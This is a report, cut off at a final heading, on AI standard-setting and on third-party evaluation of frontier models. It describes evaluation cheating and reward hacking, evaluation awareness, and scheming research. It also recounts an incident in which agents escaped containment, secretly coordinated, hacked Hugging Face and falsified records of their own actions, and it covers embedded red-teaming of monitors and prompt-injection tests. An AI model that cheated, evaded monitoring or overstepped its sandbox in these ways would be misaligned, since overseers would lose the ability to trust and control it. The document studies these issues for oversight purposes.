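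Companies can also get their existing practices adopted as standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a draft often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. This isn't always bad, since existing practice has at least been tried. But Ziosi and colleagues find that some emerging safety practices for the most advanced models fit poorly with established risk management, or may even undermine it. Copying those practices into a standard would make the problem harder to fix.

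Small firms find it harder than large ones to take part in writing standards and to comply with them. A multinational with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each, while a small German company can usually afford to join only DIN, the German one. Employees at one non-profit waited nine months just to get access to the documents. A company with a compliance department can also more easily follow a long standard that demands many procedures.

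A large developer may therefore benefit more from a standard that demands a lot of paperwork but has no pass mark than from a weak one, because the paperwork burdens small competitors without testing the developer's own model very hard. Buyers could easily mistake such a standard for a strict one.

### Counting the experts

The best-known evidence on company participation is Corporate Europe Observatory's count of JTC 21 members. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list, so the group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added some whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as members. It found 143 people:

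| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

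The list is incomplete. The Commission knew of more than 200 experts at the time, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at over 300, so the group probably found between 50% and 70% of the members. The group saw no reason to think some kinds of members were more likely than others to appear online. That seems too confident, because consultants sell their knowledge of standards and have good reason to advertise it.

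The committee's secretariat did not respond when the group asked for a list. The European Commission did answer questions. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it accepted that industry was in the majority, calling this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society was better represented than in other safety fields. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, but did not say how many members had answered.

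The two results may differ mainly in how they count consultants. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, 89 of its 143 people, or 62%, would have fallen outside industry. Nobody outside the committee can tell how the consultants described themselves. Some may well be independent, but JTC 21's rules do not require them to disclose their clients publicly.

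Figures for the national committees, which matter more in a vote, are more reliable because some national bodies publish lists of their members. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the corporate share as 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

These figures measure companies' presence, and they would look much the same if company experts had only fixed definitions and lost arguments. Evidence of influence would have to show that companies wanted a particular text, that others wanted a different one, and that the companies' version was adopted.

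### Following the text

The fight over ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to such a test. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. They had some advantages, including a Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for this item. Many of the companies already knew the standard, and using one document worldwide would have saved them money.

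They did not get what they wanted. JTC 21 agreed to go through 42001 line by line and depart from it where the Act required something else, and this work led to EN 18286. The European Commission also judged 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management duties. One objection was that 42001 covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The case suggests that a public authority that can refuse a standard can limit company influence, even in a committee with many company members.

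The companies may still have gained from the dispute. It held up work on the standard for over a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof of intent, and companies that needed the standard also lost time. But CEN and CENELEC handed six drafts to a smaller group because the standards were late.

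Corporate Europe Observatory also treats ISO's idea of risk as an example of companies framing the European debate, but the evidence for this is weaker. SC 42 inherited the idea from ISO's general risk standard, which covers organisations of every kind and defined risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including opportunities as well as harms. Technology companies therefore did not invent it for AI, though they may have been happy with it, and nobody on the committee seems to have challenged it until European experts had to apply it to a law.

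The EU code offers a different kind of evidence, because the chairs published their drafts. The December 2024 draft attached key performance indicators to its measures. An indicator gives outsiders something to check, such as a number or a deadline, whereas a measure alone may only commit a developer to doing something well. The March 2025 draft no longer included the indicators. Developers had complained that the code was too detailed and burdensome, so the change went in the direction they wanted.

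The developers may have had the indicators removed, but the order of events is also consistent with the chairs deciding for themselves that the indicators were premature or badly written. The Commission presented the March draft as a more streamlined text, and some of the indicators' content could have survived within the measures. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the comments from developers and other participants, and some record of why the chairs made the change. The written comments may be incomplete, because a developer could have made its case in the private workshops instead. Whatever the reason for the change, the later draft gave outsiders fewer explicit things to check.

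JTC 21 reveals less, because its rules keep working documents inside the standards bodies and its code of conduct bars members from revealing who said what. The Commission told the Ombudsman that publishing this material would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, found no maladministration by the Commission and accepted that the Commission reviews finished standards meaningfully, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct, so her decision does not settle how much influence companies had.

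NIST's zero drafts are easier to study because every comment becomes part of the public record. A researcher could compare a company's requests with the changes NIST made. That would work only until NIST hands the draft to a private standards body, which can rewrite it under its own confidentiality rules.

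## What does a third-party evaluator do, and what access does it need?

Without finished standards, evaluators and developers agree on the details of each evaluation themselves. Evaluators usually design the tests, but what they can conclude depends largely on what the developer lets them see.

Three of the best-known evaluators outside government focus on different dangers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, studies how much models can do without human help and whether developers could lose control of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

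Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo showed in 2024 that leading models could scheme in controlled settings, and worked with OpenAI in 2025 to measure how well training reduced scheming. SecureBio works on biological risks, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the evaluators that have tested models without their usual safeguards.

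The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits of AI models but does not perform them. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes its purpose as setting standards for these audits. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, runs the institute.

### An evaluation from start to finish

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a fairly typical evaluation before release.

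The developer and evaluator begin by agreeing which questions the evaluator will answer and on what terms. Charnock and colleagues want the contract to cover access, the handling of confidential information, conflicts of interest and legal protection. Legal protection could include a "safe harbor", a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Without one, an evaluator might avoid the tests most likely to cause trouble. A developer that decides case by case whether to invite evaluators may invite them mainly when it expects a good result.

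METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. For its June evaluation, METR (2026) used an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI provided the final model and a version without safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR also received updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's practices.

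The evaluator then chooses its tests. METR wanted to know whether the model could automate AI research, so it used software tasks of different lengths to estimate the model's "50% time horizon". This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A hospital that wants to use the model to draft discharge letters would learn very little from this number. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to specify why they developed a test, which risks or opportunities it concerns and in what contexts its results apply.

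The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Open Philanthropy lists several techniques that improve a finished model's performance, including prompting, further training and "scaffolding", which is software that helps a model use tools and work through many steps. Evaluators also need to get past refusals, because a model that declines to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure may still be able to explain it, and someone else may find a way to make it answer.

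A model's success on a task is usually more informative than its failure. If the model completes the task without cheating, it has the ability, but a failure shows only that the evaluator's methods didn't work. A more skilled or better-funded team might have gotten the model to succeed.

GPT-5.6 Sol's successes were hard to interpret because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

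| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these numbers robust, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR could not have supported it with its own measurement alone.

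The developer usually reviews the report before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would cover confidential information and not the conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

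Finally, the evaluator publishes a report, which can range from a bare statement that an evaluation took place to a full account of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement can create a false sense of security, because readers may take participation as a sign that the evaluator found no problems. A useful report also describes what access the evaluator had and what it could not examine.

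### What each level of access allows

Evaluators' access can range from using a public chat interface to working in the developer's office. Each further level of access lets them draw more conclusions.

| Access | What the evaluator can examine | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product's answers | How the product behaves in the situations tested |
| Special versions | The model without safeguards, its reasoning, or versions not yet released | What the model could do if somebody defeated the safeguards |
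| Documents and staff | Internal reports, incident records, employees' answers | Whether the developer's evidence supports its safety claims |
| Embedded work | Live systems, alongside the people who run them | Whether the safeguards work in practice |

Anyone can test a model through a public interface, including a hospital that wants to try it on a few hundred old cases. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen) without either company's involvement. An evaluator using this method does not depend on the developer's cooperation, but when a model refuses a request, the evaluator often cannot tell whether the model is unable to do the task.

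Testing a version without safeguards largely removes that ambiguity. Reading the model's reasoning can also show whether it recognised the test or planned to cheat, but only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Some evaluators also want to examine the model's internal calculations or train it themselves.

None of this shows how the developer uses the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise inside the company, often long before release, and depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. An evaluator that receives only the finished model also cannot track how its behavior changed during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one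 part of its training.

Internal documents let an evaluator check the developer's argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which it argued that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR could judge whether the argument was sound and whether the public version left out anything important. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI internally. An evaluator that works from documents and questionnaires still has to trust that they are accurate and complete.

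In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators can check a developer's claims directly. They get access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do comparable work, usually in the developer's offices. If a developer states in a document that monitoring covers nearly all of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), the evaluators can run an agent and see whether the monitor detects it. They can also ask the engineers which parts of the monitoring worry them, and follow up on odd answers the same day. However, Charnock and colleagues expect that some employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when outsiders are present.

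Apollo's work on scheming shows why the access has to match the claim. Apollo wants developers to be able to make four claims about a model:

1. Training did not reward it for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

An outside evaluator with API access can do useful work on the second claim, but the first requires access to the training process, the third requires records of internal use, and the fourth requires access to both the model's reasoning and the company's monitors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore builds the whole assessment around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims.

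### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation.

AAL-1 matched best practice in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most capable. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-2 auditor would see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company.

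AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything material. To do so, they would need a way to know that the company had not left any important computer system, training run or set of records off the list it gave them. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots to develop the methods.

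The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, so a higher level doesn't mean a company is safer. An AAL-2 audit could establish convincingly that a developer's security is poor. Deep access doesn't guarantee a high level either. An evaluator who spends a month with one monitoring system may understand it extremely well and still know nothing about how the company protects its customers' data.

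### Minimum conditions for independence

Access to a company also gives the company opportunities to influence the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations described as independent. It covers access, independence and transparency, and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

It requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclose any conflicts of interest. For example, the evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

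Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment question covers only current jobs, so someone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. He reports that one evaluator in a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company while the checklist recorded "No". He links to METR's own disclosures as evidence, so the conflict was public even though the AEF-1 answer did not show it. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could fairly easily adopt a similar period.

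He also points out that the rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation. A rival developer could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. Buyers would then have to decide for themselves how far the conflict of interest might have affected the result.

In September 2026, the Forum published a separate open letter about embedded work, with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

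- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only such things as security, privacy and trade secrets.
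- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter names AEF-1 as one example of how to codify such terms, and cites METR, SecureBio and the evaluator Transluce as early adopters. Neither document has legal force, so if a developer refuses the conditions, an evaluator's main remedy is to decline the work. That may be hard for an evaluator that depends on access for its research.

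### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems in March 2026. Anthropic uses AI agents for its own work and monitors them for signs of harmful behavior. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of this monitoring and the related security controls. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the systems, and its staff answered questions throughout.

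METR (2026) reports that Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic fixed one in less than 24 hours. None of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's already published risk report on its model. Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model (one whose goals conflict badly with its developer's), probably within days or weeks, but that any single attack was much more likely to go unnoticed.

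He also tested whether the models of the time could exploit such weaknesses. In one test, he gave models 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half of which a human had judged good and half bad, and asked them to tell the good from the bad. The best model scored 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A human researcher scored about 90% on a sample of 12. The models mostly lacked the judgement and the knowledge of Anthropic's systems needed for an effective attack.

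Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence depended on agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. A more capable model, or one that had seen the relevant code in training, might do much better against the same monitors. The overall finding is therefore more reassuring about March 2026 than about any later date.

An outsider with only API access could not have done this work, because some of the weaknesses were in how Anthropic had connected its own systems. But only one person did the assessment, and it covered a subset of the controls. Charnock and colleagues also note that METR did not report testing what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. That step matters because even a correct alarm is of little use if nobody reads it in time.

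Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. METR published a short summary in March and more detailed findings in May. Later in the year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR announced in October that the pair, too, had found several new vulnerabilities.

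### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when some of them escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the agents' behaviour, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the analysis ran to 91 pages.

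Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they had agreed to answer. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the exercise had contributed to their behaviour.

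The agreement excluded some questions a worried customer might ask first. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how much damage the attack did, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also did not examine a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Within these limits, they found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received exercises that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts.

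The investigators were supposed to visit only once. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators noted that this collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. To test how complete the larger collection was, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

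Other evaluators could copy this kind of check, because it doesn't depend on the developer's word that nothing is missing. Its weakness here was that the messages also came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not completely rule out that agents had altered them. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, where they might have looked for other traces. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

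There was also too much for the investigators to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing and raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart.

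GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and to describe their deception too kindly. They saw no case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Another developer's model might have been a better assistant, but OpenAI would have had to allow its confidential transcripts to be sent to a competitor's system.

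OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The report provides strong evidence about what the agents did during one week, but almost none about whether OpenAI could prevent it from happening again.

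### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves developers plenty of room to refuse, and they have some good reasons for wanting it.

Security is perhaps the strongest reason to limit an evaluator's access. An evaluator with deep remote access gives thieves another way in, and could be easier to attack than the developer. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A stolen key to a developer's internal systems could be much more serious. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker might copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained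 model, or remove its safety controls.

They propose bringing the evaluator to the data. The developer can supply laptops, log what evaluators do, supervise them in secure rooms and check what they take away. European Central Bank inspectors already work in lockable offices at the banks they inspect, with read-only access to the relevant systems. On this argument, security is a reason to prefer embedded work to deep remote access, though a cautious developer might at first think almost the opposite.

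Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way. Evaluators who sit among a company's researchers will overhear things, and they could take a useful training method with them to their next job. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year after leaving their agency before they take paid work from a bank they supervised. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor. But few people are qualified to do this work, and a waiting period would probably discourage some of them.

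Assessments also take up employees' time, often when they are busiest. METR and Redwood spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers who were still investigating the incident. Standard contracts and a designated contact person could reduce the burden, and evaluators based permanently at the company would not have to relearn its systems for every assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. An AI company's systems change much faster than a reactor, which strengthens the case for permanent evaluators but also gives them more work.

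Developers also worry about what evaluators might find. An embarrassing discovery can damage a company's reputation, and a court can demand the records. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of such demands and ask the court for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will still have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything unwelcome would provide no assurance. But while assessments remain voluntary, developers that agree to them take a risk that others avoid.

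Some of the protections can weaken an evaluation. A developer that controls the evaluator's laptop, notes and movements can slow an inconvenient inquiry in many ways, even unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers grant requests for relevant information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. They also propose continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

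Developers have promised much of this access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the planned investigations but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

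## What does a passed evaluation prove?

If an evaluator has no ties to the developer, gets all the access it asks for and finds nothing wrong, buyers have learned something about the model. But a pass supports a narrower claim than most of them would infer, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### Three hundred clean letters

An independent laboratory has the hospital's model draft 300 discharge letters, and none of them leaves out a drug allergy. If the model omits an allergy from each letter with probability p, independently of the other letters, the chance of 300 clean letters is (1 − p)^300. This is about 5% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

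A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/n. To derive this, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
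| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The figure of 10,000 is an upper limit, and the model might never fail at all. Even that limit isn't certain, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would still handle 300 letters without a failure about one time in twenty. If a developer submitted 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%, even if nobody meant to game the test. Buyers should therefore know how many attempts a pass took.

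The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the laboratory made its 300 letters by rewording the notes of ten patients, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a patient's notes, the laboratory has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

The bound also holds only if the laboratory notices every failure. If its checker misses half of the omissions, the bound doubles to 2%. This is a practical problem in tests of AI agents, where the failure is often reward hacking, which means the agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the task as intended. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it. Efroni therefore plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that software can record whether an agent took one.

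### When real use is harder than the test

The upper bound applies only to letters like those in the test. Suppose the model omits an allergy from one in a thousand letters when the ward notes are tidy, and from one in five when they are messy. A laboratory that tests 300 letters written from tidy notes will probably see no omissions. If a tenth of the hospital's notes are messy, the real failure rate is about 2.1%, twice the upper bound. Testing more letters from tidy notes would increase the laboratory's confidence without correcting the error, which comes from leaving out the messy notes.

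AI agents can also behave worse in groups than they do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see what their teammates had submitted. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. An evaluator that tests agents one at a time could honestly report a low rate of cheating to a company that plans to use them in teams. The company's failures would tend to come in clusters, which may be harder to deal with than the same number spread evenly over a year.

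### One version in one setting

A pass applies only to the version that the evaluator tested, and Kalkar and colleagues want a new assessment whenever the developer releases an update. Even a full version number can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A test showing that Fable refuses to help with an attack therefore doesn't show whether Mythos would refuse.

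OpenAI notes that the scaffolding around a model can also change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If the laboratory pasted ward notes into a prompt but the hospital lets the model search its patient records, the laboratory tested a different system from the one the hospital uses.

New evidence can weaken an old result even if the model hasn't changed. In a September 2026 system card (a developer's published account of its tests on a model), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

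### Tests that measure something else

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of a set of hacking tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. For the rest of the passes, they cheated in ways such as searching the internet for published solutions. A buyer who took the pass rate as a measure of hacking skill would have overestimated that skill by more than half.

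Other testers have found the same problem. Britain's AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. On its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The real rates may be higher. NIST had people confirm each case of cheating it reported, but warned that its software could have missed others.

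Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, the opposite effect of cheating, so a model with dangerous abilities can pass an evaluation that should have caught them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluations as establishing lower bounds on what a model can do, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, show how much the number of attempts matters. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the security company Gray Swan found a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would work on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, each would work about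 17% of the time, and an evaluator that tried only one would pass the model about five times out of six.

### Models that recognise a test

Laboratories can fix many of these problems with more varied cases and more effort. "Evaluation awareness" is harder to deal with. Apollo Research (2026) defines it as a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt its responses, for instance by behaving more safely. If a model recognises the test, a sample of 30,000 letters gives a very precise measurement of its behaviour under testing, which may differ from its behaviour in real use.

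*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures on evaluation awareness from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant the model privately treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

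The card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, and cheema reasonably objects that readers need this to decide how much to trust the audit. In what appears to be a test, a model may behave better because it appears to be observed, or more recklessly because its actions appear to have no real consequences.

A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more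 widely, an evaluator that uses the same test on both versions could mistake better recognition of tests for better behaviour.

### What a comparison can show

Comparing models on the same tests avoids some of these difficulties, because a badly designed task is at least equally bad for every model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is a good recent case. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as an average over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had been asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

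| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Small gaps are much less informative. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so buyers can't tell whether it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. A certificate for a whole brand would be nearly useless, since Google's models appear both near the top of the table and at the very bottom.

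The rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie here, but on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to run, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. Anthropic cautions that even within its own audits, differences between models may partly reflect which test setups the researchers happened to find. Testing for a different hazard can also reverse the order. InternetUA reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection.

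The tracker tests models, not developers' practices. It has no benchmark for omitted allergies and doesn't define an acceptable rate. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cheating runs a day if the tasks offered the same incentives to cheat as the test scenarios. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how realistic the items are.

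Gray Swan also has commercial interests in the industry it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but, as Faisal notes, it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, although Nvidia's model ranked last on prompt injection, which is some evidence against favouritism. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models ranked best on cheating. The results may be entirely fair, but a buyer choosing between OpenAI and a rival would want another evaluator to repeat the tests.

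### How to word a certificate

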